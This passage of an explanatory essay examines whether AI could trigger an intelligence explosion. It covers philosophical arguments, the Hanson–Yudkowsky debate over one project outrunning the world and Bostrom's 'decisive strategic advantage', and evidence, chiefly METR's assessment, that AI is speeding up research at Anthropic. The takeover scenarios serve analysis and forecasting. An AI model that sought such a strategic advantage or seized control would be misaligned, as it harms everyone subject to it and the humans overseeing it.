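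Thorstad writes that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion. But the algorithm in his example still becomes ten times as fast, which supports a weaker claim. Bottlenecks can also move, because when one part of a process holds up everything else, finding a way around it becomes very valuable, and an AI workforce could put all its effort into doing so. It is unclear whether computing power would be such a bottleneck, because Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from the same data.

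Physical limits are harder to get around. When Thorstad wrote, the transistors in the best chips were only about ten times as wide as a typical atom. Packing them more tightly makes circuits overheat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. He concludes that any route to better AI will eventually run into limits like these, and that progress will slow while people look for another route.

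Nearly everyone who expects an intelligence explosion agrees that it would eventually stop. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level intelligence is physically possible on a tiny fraction of a data centre's power. This suggests that machines could improve a great deal by using energy and hardware better, even if transistors stopped shrinking. How much they could improve is unknown and cannot be inferred from the limits on transistors.

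### More computing power, modest gains

Computer hardware has improved exponentially, but Thorstad argues that the intelligence of computers has not. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power led to only linear gains in performance at chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and modelling underground oil reservoirs. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold, from 3,500 to 114 billion, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. If exponential growth in hardware produces only linear growth in intelligence, exponential growth in intelligence would require hardware to grow faster than exponentially.

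Whether progress in chess and Go looks steady or accelerating depends partly on the choice of scale, because ratings in both games are logarithmic. A program that gains 400 points a decade improves in a straight line on the rating scale, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise about tenfold each decade. Neither the rating nor the odds is obviously the right measure of intelligence.

Thorstad challenged defenders of the thesis to find measures that show consistent exponential growth. A year later, METR published a good candidate, an index of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, which it found had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This weakens the claim that performance grows linearly at best. It does not show that intelligence grows faster than its inputs, because the computing power and money behind the systems were also growing exponentially in those years.

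Extra hardware can also speed up research without making any system more intelligent, because it can run more copies of an AI researcher.

### Thorstad on Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad thinks the two main philosophical arguments for an intelligence explosion do not overcome these doubts. Chalmers's main evidence for his proportionality thesis was the contrast between Turing and an average person. Thorstad objects that one example from the earliest days of computing cannot show that high returns would last. He also says Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

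Chalmers could rewrite the argument so that it concerns design ability throughout, but Thorstad thinks the example would then fail for two reasons. Turing's machines may have been unable to design anything. Turing's own achievements also suggest that he was far better at design than an average person, so the example would no longer show a small difference leading to a large one.

Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, agree that the proportionality thesis needs more evidence but find it less outlandish than it first seems. A 10% gain in one system's intelligence might help human engineers improve a different system that is better at design, though this might take years of trial and error. Allowing for such indirect and delayed gains makes the thesis easier to believe, but it also means slower progress. At 10% a generation, machines would need 49 generations to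 become a hundred times as intelligent, which would take almost 150 years if each generation took three years.

Bostrom gave five reasons to expect that machine intelligence would be easy to improve. Thorstad accepts that engineers could plausibly make progress in three of these ways, by simplifying the first brain emulations, training systems on more material and running them on better hardware. But he sees no reason why the gains would be large and lasting enough to produce superintelligence. For example, Bostrom suggested that a system might improve by absorbing the Library of Congress, but humanity as a whole already has that knowledge. Bostrom's other two reasons are that one clever software insight might be enough, and that AI might start to improve rapidly once its general reasoning became good enough. Thorstad replies that both are possible but largely restate the conclusion.

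Bostrom also used Moore's law to argue for hyperbolic growth. Suppose a system's capability, *I*, doubles every 18 months under constant human effort. The absolute gain grows each period, so each unit of capability must be getting easier to add, with resistance falling in proportion to 1/*I*. If the system takes over the work and its effort is proportional to *I*, the rate of improvement, which is effort divided by resistance, is proportional to *I*², and growth is hyperbolic.

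Thorstad points out that human effort increased, since doubling chip density took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971, and that intelligence did not double whenever the number of transistors did. He concludes that resistance to improvement has been rising, and that Bostrom's model would then not produce even exponential growth.

Thorstad's conclusion also depends on how intelligence relates to hardware. With the correction for effort alone, growth in the model remains hyperbolic, because density rose about three-million-fold over the same period and each additional transistor still became far easier to add despite the 18-fold rise in effort. If every doubling of density adds the same fixed amount of intelligence, however, each unit of intelligence became 18 times as hard to add. Nobody has shown that this is the right way to measure intelligence, but Bostrom had not shown that intelligence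 doubles with every doubling of hardware either.

### The complexity brake

Even if an intelligence explosion is possible, it can't start until machines are good enough at research. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), whose title mocks Kurzweil's book, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves accepted that a singularity might one day occur but thought it was a very long way off.

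AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out Allen and Greaves's argument that faster computers are not enough for human-level AI, because someone also has to find the right software. That would require understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. They thought all three unlikely by 2045. They argued that discoveries about the brain come irregularly and that progress meets a "complexity brake": the more scientists understand about the mind, the more complicated the next level turns out to be.

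Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read the book. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, had already made his main argument against claims that the brain is too complex, which is that the brain's design must be much simpler than the finished brain because it fits in the genome. The genome is far too small to list every connection between neurons, so growth and learning must supply most of the detail. This is a good reason to think that a fairly short description of a learning system exists. But that description may still be hard to find, and a genome also depends on living cells to interpret it.

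AI Impacts found the argument impossible to judge without comparable measures of progress in brain science and AI. Since then, developers have built systems that converse, write programs and do mathematics by training networks on huge amounts of data. They needed no detailed understanding of the brain, which counts against Allen and Greaves's argument. Igor Aleksander, one of the commentators on Chalmers's paper, had likewise claimed that building a greater-than-human intelligence would require a complete psychology of our own. Chalmers replied in 2012 that machine learning might take a route quite different from human intelligence, which it later did.

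A complexity brake could still slow progress. Researchers understand little of what happens inside a large network, so they rely on trial and error. Trials that need a lot of computing power would hold back an AI workforce that was short of it.

### Surroundings and society

The AI researcher François Chollet claimed in his blog post *The Singularity is not coming* that science progresses only linearly, even though the number of scientists rises exponentially and each generation builds on earlier results. He expected a self-improving AI to stagnate for similar reasons.

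In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, Chollet argued that a mind is adapted to a particular body and way of life, and that a child who grows up without human contact never develops ordinary human abilities. People solve difficult problems mostly with the help of things outside their heads, such as language, books, tools and institutions. People with very high IQs seldom achieve exceptional things, which suggests that their circumstances limit them more than their brains do. On this view, civilization as a whole designs AI, so adding one machine somewhat more intelligent than a person would make about as much difference as adding one very clever person.

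Yudkowsky replied that surroundings matter, but what a mind can do with them depends on its brain. Chimpanzees live on the same planet as people but cannot learn physics even when people raise them. Chalmers had already responded to commentators who stressed the body and culture. He said developers could build these in by giving an AI a robotic body, surrounding it with other intelligent systems, or simulating the whole environment.

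Developers have now done this to some extent. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and companies can run many copies that divide up work and share results. Chollet's objection is therefore strong against an isolated machine that becomes superintelligent just by thinking, but weaker against an AI industry with millions of artificial researchers. Even those researchers would have to learn about the world partly by experiment, and some experiments, such as a five-year drug trial, take the same time however intelligent the researchers are.

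Civilization's steady progress is also weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it seems. In Kremer's model, growth stopped accelerating because birth rates fell, but an economy that could manufacture its researchers would not be limited by birth rates.

### Intelligence as a single quantity

The idea of machines a thousand times as intelligent as people assumes that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. Kevin Kelly argues on his blog, The Technium, that intelligence has more than one dimension. If it had only one, zoologists should be able to rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla by intelligence, but there is no scientific evidence for such a ranking. Each animal thinks well in some ways and badly in others.

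Even a reliable ranking of intelligence might not be enough to make sense of the proportionality thesis. Bales and colleagues point out that if design ability *C* is proportional to intelligence *I*, then *C* = *aI* for some constant *a*, and this is meaningful only if a statement like "twice as intelligent" is. Many useful scales do not allow such statements. Geologists rank minerals by hardness from 1 to 10 according to which scratches which, but a mineral ranked 8 is not twice as hard as one ranked 4. If intelligence can only be ranked in this way, the proportionality thesis cannot be meaningfully stated, so it is neither true nor false.

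Thorstad suggests Chollet's measure of intelligence as one possibility. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and tests it with visual puzzles called ARC. But the score is a percentage, so it cannot show growth by factors of ten. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, verified a score of 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on the original version, so a system a thousand times better at learning could score only 2.5 points more.

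In his commentary on Chalmers's paper, the philosopher Daniel Dennett raised the related worry that any measure of intelligence people devised would be too centred on humans. Chalmers answered that such a measure would still capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would matter. His version of the argument that doesn't use the word "intelligence" also avoids the problem. Bales and colleagues suggest skill at designing and training AI systems as the ability that might feed back on itself.

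Economists do roughly this when they measure how much research a given amount of computing power can do. Researchers can check a claim that AI has made research ten times as fast by counting results or timing projects, so the measurability objection doesn't affect it. The objection does affect the further claim that a system a thousand times as good at AI research would be a thousand times as good at politics or war. Those abilities may improve at very different rates.

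### Could one project outrun the world?

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias who would benefit from rapid self-improvement. Both thought machine intelligence could transform the world very quickly, but they disagreed about whether a single project could grow so fast that it overtook everyone else combined, a scenario they nicknamed "foom".

Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI could pull ahead of its rivals. He compared it to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. For weeks the pile could not sustain a reaction. Then the team added one more layer, each fission caused slightly more than one further fission on average, and the reaction grew by itself. A program that could improve its own code might cross a similar threshold while rival programs were still below it. He also argued that human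 brains are fairly similar in design to chimpanzee brains, yet people dominate the planet, so a few crucial insights might be worth more than a lot of accumulated knowledge.

Hanson thought that intelligence depends mostly on a huge number of separate pieces of knowledge and skill, rather than on a single secret. One project would produce only a small share of them and would have to buy, copy or trade for the rest. Farming and industry each sped up growth enormously, but the methods spread, and no single village or company took over the world.

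Hanson also discussed Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory in the 1960s built computer tools to help people work together, including on building better tools. The laboratory invented the mouse and did pioneering work on hypertext, but it never got far ahead of the rest of the computer industry, which adopted many of its ideas. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools left his engineers' brains unchanged, whereas an AI would be improving the system that makes the improvements. He also doubted that rival AI systems could easily exchange parts of their minds the way companies trade goods.

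The faster projects grow, the larger the lead in capability that a given head start produces. Suppose a project is three months ahead of its nearest rival and both grow at the same steady rate. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 19% ahead. If it doubles every month, roughly the rate Hanson expects for the whole economy after the next transition, the leader is 8 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 8,000 times. Hanson can accept this effect and still deny that one project would keep its lead, because rivals might copy or buy its improvements before the gap became so large.

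Bostrom later argued that a single project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage" and then control the world. Thorstad points out that this depends heavily on a fast takeoff. He also notes that Bostrom acknowledged slower growth would give rivals more time to compete and society more time to react. Thorstad's reasons for doubting rapid growth are therefore also reasons to doubt that one project would take over, even if they do not rule out superintelligence.

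Both sides have found some support in later AI results. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned Go without studying any human games and within days surpassed the version that had beaten the world champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a simple method can overtake centuries of human knowledge. Hanson replied that Go was one narrow task, and that a general intelligence would need a great many tools that good.

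Large language models use a few general methods, as Yudkowsky might have expected, but they also need vast amounts of text, hardware and money, so a small team in a basement is unlikely to win. Several companies have produced models of similar ability within months of one another, partly by copying each other's methods. That fits Hanson's account better, but it happened while people did most of the research and moved between companies. A company whose best researchers were AI systems could keep those systems, and most of their discoveries, to itself.

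## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI systems now write most of the code at Anthropic. From facts like this, people conclude that AI does a growing share of AI research, that this speeds up progress, and that faster progress leads to further acceleration. The evidence is weaker for each successive claim. AI could do more of the work without speeding up progress, for example if a lab's programs were ready in an hour but its researchers still waited a month for each experiment to finish. Progress could also double in speed and then stay at that speed because the feedback is too weak to raise it further.

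All three claims are called recursive self-improvement, which makes the debate hard to follow. In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham observe that everyone uses the term for feedback from what models can do to how quickly they improve. Some people apply it to any such feedback, however weak, while others reserve it for feedback above a certain strength. Weak feedback clearly exists already, but an intelligence explosion requires strong feedback.

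### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic has published the most figures. *When AI builds itself*, which it published in June 2026, describes how its staff wrote their own code until 2023, then used chatbots for short snippets, and from 2025 let coding agents write and edit entire files. By May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its software. The share had been below 5% before the company previewed its programming tool, Claude Code, in early 2025, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Code output per person had also risen eightfold.

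These figures measure who writes the code, but researchers also choose questions, design experiments and interpret results. In September Anthropic published a broader measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" while people supervise. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings, so the measure depends partly on how well Claude judges its own work.

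OpenAI announced in the same month that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It meant a system that works under human direction and completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the research priorities. OpenAI's researchers had begun to use AI heavily. A chart from an OpenAI report, which Willison (2026) posted on his blog, shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. But people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. Agents that need this much help are useful, but a lab could not hand its research over to them.

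Both companies were evaluating their own products. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a small independent test from July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both pieces of research. A repeat of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result. The test covered only two cases, and both companies have since released stronger models. Still, it separates engineering from research judgement, which the figures on merged code cannot do.

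METR also tested AI models on a task with a clearer score, the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Contributors had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the most active and estimated that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500, with most of the time spent on ideas that failed. It then let six AI models work alone from the March 2026 record, each with a budget of up to $10,000. The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions. At the human rate, $10,000 would have paid for an improvement of about 4%.

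This test was difficult because people had found the easy improvements before it started. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps people pick apples but can reach only the low ones. It might pick most of the apples in a fresh orchard but almost none in one that people have already picked. The share of apples it picks is therefore a poor measure of how much it adds to the harvest. If people could have picked the low apples quickly themselves, the robot saves them only that time, and the high apples still limit the harvest.

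### What the extra code is worth

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used the eightfold rise in merged code to estimate how much more the average Anthropic researcher gets done. Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents alone must have at least doubled the average researcher's productivity, whichever standard economic model he used. He stressed that this was his own view and that others at METR disagreed.

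He starts from the fact that faster coding cannot raise research output much if everything else stays slow. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and each project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, they could only double the other work by moving their coding hours to it, so they would have no use for more than twice as much code, as noted in a comment on Kwa's analysis. An eightfold rise in code therefore suggests that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. In another standard model, output is the square root of code times other work, so eight times the code with no change in other work gives 2.8 times the output.

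The weak assumption is that a line of code is still as useful as it was before 2025. When code becomes nearly free, people ask for programs they would never have paid a programmer to write, and AI systems may use more lines for the same job. If half of the new code were padding, useful code output would have risen fourfold, and the same formula would give 2.

Experiments could avoid these assumptions by timing people with and without AI. METR did this with experienced open-source programmers in early 2025 and found that AI tools made them 19% slower, although they believed the tools had made them faster. When METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, it estimated speedups of 18% for returning programmers and 4% for new recruits. Both estimates are probably too low because the experiment missed the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some programmers refused to take part, even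 at $50 an hour, because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without it. As AI gets more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, so this kind of evidence will get harder to collect.

Surveys are easier to run but much less reliable. In spring 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Mythos made its employees about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI if every technical employee could do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood thought this very unlikely. METR (2026) had similar doubts about a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, because the sample was small, the questions were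 coarse and people are bad at judging productivity gains. Survey answers are also hard to interpret because "productive" has at least two meanings. In a later survey of technical workers, METR (2026) distinguished speed, meaning how much faster someone does the same tasks, from value, meaning how much more their team gets from the work.

By October, Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them 12 times as productive, double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Even if they were right about their own tasks, the company was not necessarily moving 12 times as fast. If AI made half of the necessary steps in a project 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the project would go only 1.85 times as fast. METR found a similar speedup when it measured the company's progress directly.

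### The public record of progress

The most direct evidence that AI speeds up its own development would be a rise in the pace of progress that nothing else explains. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, shows no clear acceleration during 2026. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, compared with Epoch's estimates of 14 to 15 points a year since 2024.

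AI progress sped up earlier, but probably not because of research done by AI. Epoch AI examined four measures of capability and found that on three of them, models trained to reason step by step improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth, an index built from the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. Within the same few months, developers gave models more computing power to think with before answering and used much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for success. People invented these methods, which arrived before coding agents did much of the development work. Faster improvement is therefore weak evidence that AI is speeding up its own development unless someone can rule out a new method as the cause.

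METR's index of task length also seemed to rise faster in early 2026, but by then the tests were nearly too easy to measure the change. Understanding AI explains that to find the limit of a model's ability, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it cannot. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left its upper limit very uncertain. Nobody could tell whether the jump was real or came from having too few difficult tasks.

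People outside the companies can also study only released models. A lab can use a new model for months before selling it, and if AI is speeding up research, the newest models should have the strongest effect. Progress inside a company could therefore be accelerating while the public trend looks steady, and checking this requires information from inside the company.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

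Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR assessed whether AI was speeding up AI research and development at Anthropic. Anthropic let METR's staff interview its researchers and see data on training methods and computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and the company's own forecasts. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November and is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI development, though outsiders can check very little of it.

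The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

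Anthropic was training with more and more computing power, but steady growth cannot explain a change of pace, and METR was confident that this growth had not sped up since October 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%", according to its report as quoted on Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog. If this means 80% of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.7 times the old one.

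The 80% figure is a judgement that readers cannot retrace, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic was concerned that the details could help other developers go faster. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit the evidence together. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though they give it free access to their models.

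Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's own reasons for caution. Anthropic's index measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress on other kinds of work may be slower. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 20% higher than the one METR used for comparison, the speedup falls from 1.9x to about 1.6x.

METR's interviews also suggest a smaller role for AI than the 26% of research that Claude "leads". Researchers told METR that AI mostly assists them, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. In a statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Most of the measured speedup therefore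 comes from people working faster with AI, so the second claim can be true well before AI does research alone.

### Do METR and Anthropic disagree?

Published estimates of how much AI is speeding up its own development are closer together than the headline findings from Anthropic and METR suggest. In September, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration of its research in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document that covers the model's safety tests. Six weeks later, METR reported a pace of about double.

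| Source | Estimated pace compared with before | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | Faster, but by less than 2 | Anthropic's own judgement |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 | No sustained doubling |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 | Benchmark scores, without the newest internal models |
| METR, November | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Benchmark scores, including unreleased models |

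The two system-card estimates come from Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He explains that adding recent unreleased models raises the figure from 1.7 to 1.9. With released models only, someone could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same, but the unreleased models make this much less plausible. As measurements, these estimates are compatible with METR's, since METR's range includes 1.7 and its central figure is slightly below 2. If AI caused only four-fifths of the speedup, its own contribution is further below 2.

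Anthropic's description of the evidence is disputed. Its safety policy treats a dramatic acceleration of research as a warning sign, so it matters whether the company describes the speedup as "almost 2" or "less than 2" times. In August it told the public that AI was not yet speeding up its research "by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. Brinsa also reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

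METR reviewed the August report separately in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. It also concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He also promised an analysis by the company within weeks, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

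The steady trend in Epoch's public index is also compatible with METR's finding. Epoch follows the best released model from any company, while METR followed only Anthropic and included its internal models. Anthropic could speed up by catching up with its rivals while the industry's best score rose at its usual rate. But if Anthropic's internal models are improving twice as fast, the public index should start to rise faster as those models come out. If it doesn't, the speedup was probably smaller than METR thinks or confined to the tasks in Anthropic's index.

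### Does the speedup feed itself?

A feedback loop can double a company's pace of progress and still be much too weak to cause an explosion. On the scale that Cunningham and colleagues use, a loop is self-sustaining above 1, and the one inside AI companies has a strength of roughly 0.6. Suppose that more money, staff and computing power alone would improve AI by 10% a year. With a loop of strength 0.6, that 10% leads to a further 6%, the 6% leads to 3.6%, and so on, which adds up to 25% a year. With a strength of 0.2, the total would be 12.5%. Strengthening the loop from 0.2 to 0.6 would therefore double the pace of progress, but the pace would then stay at 25% a year unless the loop became stronger still. At 0.9 the total would be 100%, and at 1 it would grow without limit. METR's doubling therefore does not show that the loop is self-sustaining, but it would be very important if the loop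 were still getting stronger.

Ramez Naam thinks the loop is much further from the threshold. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, a guest post on Noahpinion in September, he estimated that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to cause an explosion, while Cunningham and colleagues' estimate implies only about 1.7 times. Naam starts from OpenAI's data, which he reads as showing that AI can automate only short pieces of research. He then allows for diminishing returns, with each gain in capability speeding up research less than the one before, and for the exponentially growing computing power and money that further progress would need. As of September, he saw no sign that AI progress had accelerated.

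METR's report has weakened the last of these reasons. Naam's estimate corresponds to a loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2 on Cunningham and colleagues' scale, which should raise the pace of progress by only 11% to 25%. METR thinks AI has raised Anthropic's pace by about 70%. The comparison is rough, because the scale describes long-run growth across AI companies, while METR measured a single year at one company. But if METR is roughly right, the loop is unlikely to be as weak as Naam estimated. The report doesn't affect his argument about diminishing returns, because we can't tell from a one-year speedup whether the next gain will be smaller.

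The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also put diminishing returns at the center of their model of recursive self-improvement. They agree that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of it has cost more than the last. According to Noahpinion's summary, their model leads them to conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Progress can speed up even as it gets more expensive. A company that doubles its yearly progress while tripling its research spending, for example, pays 50% more for each unit of progress. This rising cost makes an intelligence explosion less likely, because each improvement in AI has to help research more than the last one did just to produce the next. An explosion is still possible, since most of the past spending went on people and hardware, and the cost of AI systems that do research might fall much faster than the cost of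 finding ideas rises.

Better models also earn more money, which companies can spend on computing power to develop still better models. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* finds that this economic feedback and the technological kind can together offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026.

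Todd attributes the faster growth in the total to Anthropic's rising share of it, not to feedback. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year, and Anthropic tenfold. He thought it was too early to tell whether a real acceleration would follow. The same effect could mislead anyone who measures AI progress by averaging over companies or tasks, because the average speeds up as the fastest-improving part comes to dominate, even if every part keeps improving at its old rate.

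The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues the opposite. He compares AI research with mathematics. By his account, models that could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 had solved a Millennium Prize problem by 2026. Wherever a computer can check the answers and give a model thousands of rounds of practice, AI has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. Patel thinks AI research is that kind of field because much of it consists of persistently trying many ideas and connecting results from neighbouring subjects.

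Patel estimates that each automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person. He says AI systems already work about ten times as fast as people and can also work nights and weekends. The 168 hours in a week are a little over four times a 40-hour working week, so the two factors multiply to about 42, which Patel rounds up to 50.

The calculation is a reasonable estimate of how long AI researchers would work, but progress also depends on how many experiments they can run. Whitfill and Wu could not settle from spending data whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. If extra researchers can't, most of the 50-fold gain would be lost to waiting for experiments. The comparison with mathematics has a similar weakness, because a computer can check a proof in minutes, but the only sure way to tell whether an idea improves the largest models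 is to train one, which can take months.

Patel's theory also implies that AI should do especially well at research that can be scored automatically. The NanoGPT speedrun is scored this way, yet six models working alone added little to it in spring 2026. However, AI was also adding little to mathematics shortly before that changed, and the models have improved a lot since the spring. Repeating the speedrun test with the newest models would be an easy way to test his theory.

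### What AI researchers expect

AI researchers used to lean sceptical about an intelligence explosion. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. One question described a feedback loop in which AI systems do nearly all research and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in under five years. Only 29% thought this argument was likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21% put the odds at about even, and half thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. AI did almost no research at the time, so respondents could judge only the abstract argument.

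In August and September 2025, Severin Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI to progress gradually from a tool to an autonomous developer, but they disagreed about what would happen next. Researchers at the leading companies took explosive growth more seriously than academics did. This split does not show who is right, because the academics may know less about the newest systems and the company researchers may be more inclined to believe in the importance of their own work.

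The interviews do not measure how far opinion has moved since 2017, because someone can consider a risk urgent without thinking it likely, and because Field's group chose 25 people rather than sampling the whole field. But one of the interviewees' predictions has held up well. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the AI systems most capable of research for internal use, and a year later METR found that the latest part of Anthropic's speedup came from unreleased models.

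The speedup also surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Since METR's team expected otherwise, it is less likely that their expectations biased the result. The surprise also suggests that even well-informed forecasts of the next few years should have wide margins of error.

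### Telling steady progress from an explosion

Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation of METR's results leads to full recursive self-improvement in less than a year. But one doubling of the pace is equally consistent with the pace staying at twice the old level, falling back as the easy improvements run out, or doubling again. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it is not confident in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

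The clearest sign of an explosion would be progress that kept speeding up after computing power, money and staff had stopped growing. Without that outside growth, progress slows down if the feedback loop is weak and speeds up if it is strong. The table shows how long each doubling of AI efficiency would take if outside resources stayed constant and the first doubling took six months.

| Doubling | Loop strength 0.6 | Loop strength 1 | Loop strength 1.2 |
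|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 7.9 months | 6 months | 5.2 months |
| Third | 10.4 months | 6 months | 4.5 months |
| Fourth | 13.8 months | 6 months | 4.0 months |

Two consecutive doublings would not be enough to tell these cases apart, because METR's measurements are too uncertain. By the fourth doubling, though, the weakest loop takes more than three times as long as the strongest.

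Companies are not going to freeze their computing power to settle the question, so an evaluator with METR's level of access could instead subtract the effect of growing resources and check whether the remaining progress came faster with each new model. The evaluator would need to give every generation the same tests, hard enough for the newest systems, and to have scores for internal models from the date researchers started using them. It would also help to know how much research each generation did without people, since human decisions could still slow a lab down. If progress per unit of resources kept speeding up over three or four generations, a new method or a lucky year would be unlikely to be the explanation. If it levelled off at about twice the old pace, AI would have become an extremely useful research tool, much as Anthropic's staff describe it now.

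## Does a possible singularity give us reason to act now?

Nobody can yet tell whether AI progress will explode, level off or continue at about its present pace. But people often prepare for dangers that may never arrive, and Chalmers thought that "even a small chance" of a singularity was reason enough to ask how to influence it. Asking that question takes little effort. A chance that justifies some thinking may not justify halting AI research, so the argument has to be stronger when the proposed action requires more sacrifice.

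Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. The chance of a singularity is not negligible.
2. The difference between a good outcome and a bad one is very large.
3. The outcome is not already fixed.
4. Effort can, on balance, make a good outcome more likely.
5. Some of that effort will do more good now than later.

If all five are true, some effort now is worth making. Very high stakes can justify that effort even if the chance is small, but not if people have no power to change the outcome.

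The claim about probability is the easiest to accept. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, 53% of the machine learning researchers who answered a 2023 survey by AI Impacts thought an intelligence explosion was at least 50% likely. The share was about the same in the 2017 survey by Grace and colleagues. Researchers' opinions are weak evidence about the future, but the claim needs little evidence. Even someone who doubts that an explosion will happen can accept it, unless they are nearly certain it won't.

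### What a small chance is worth

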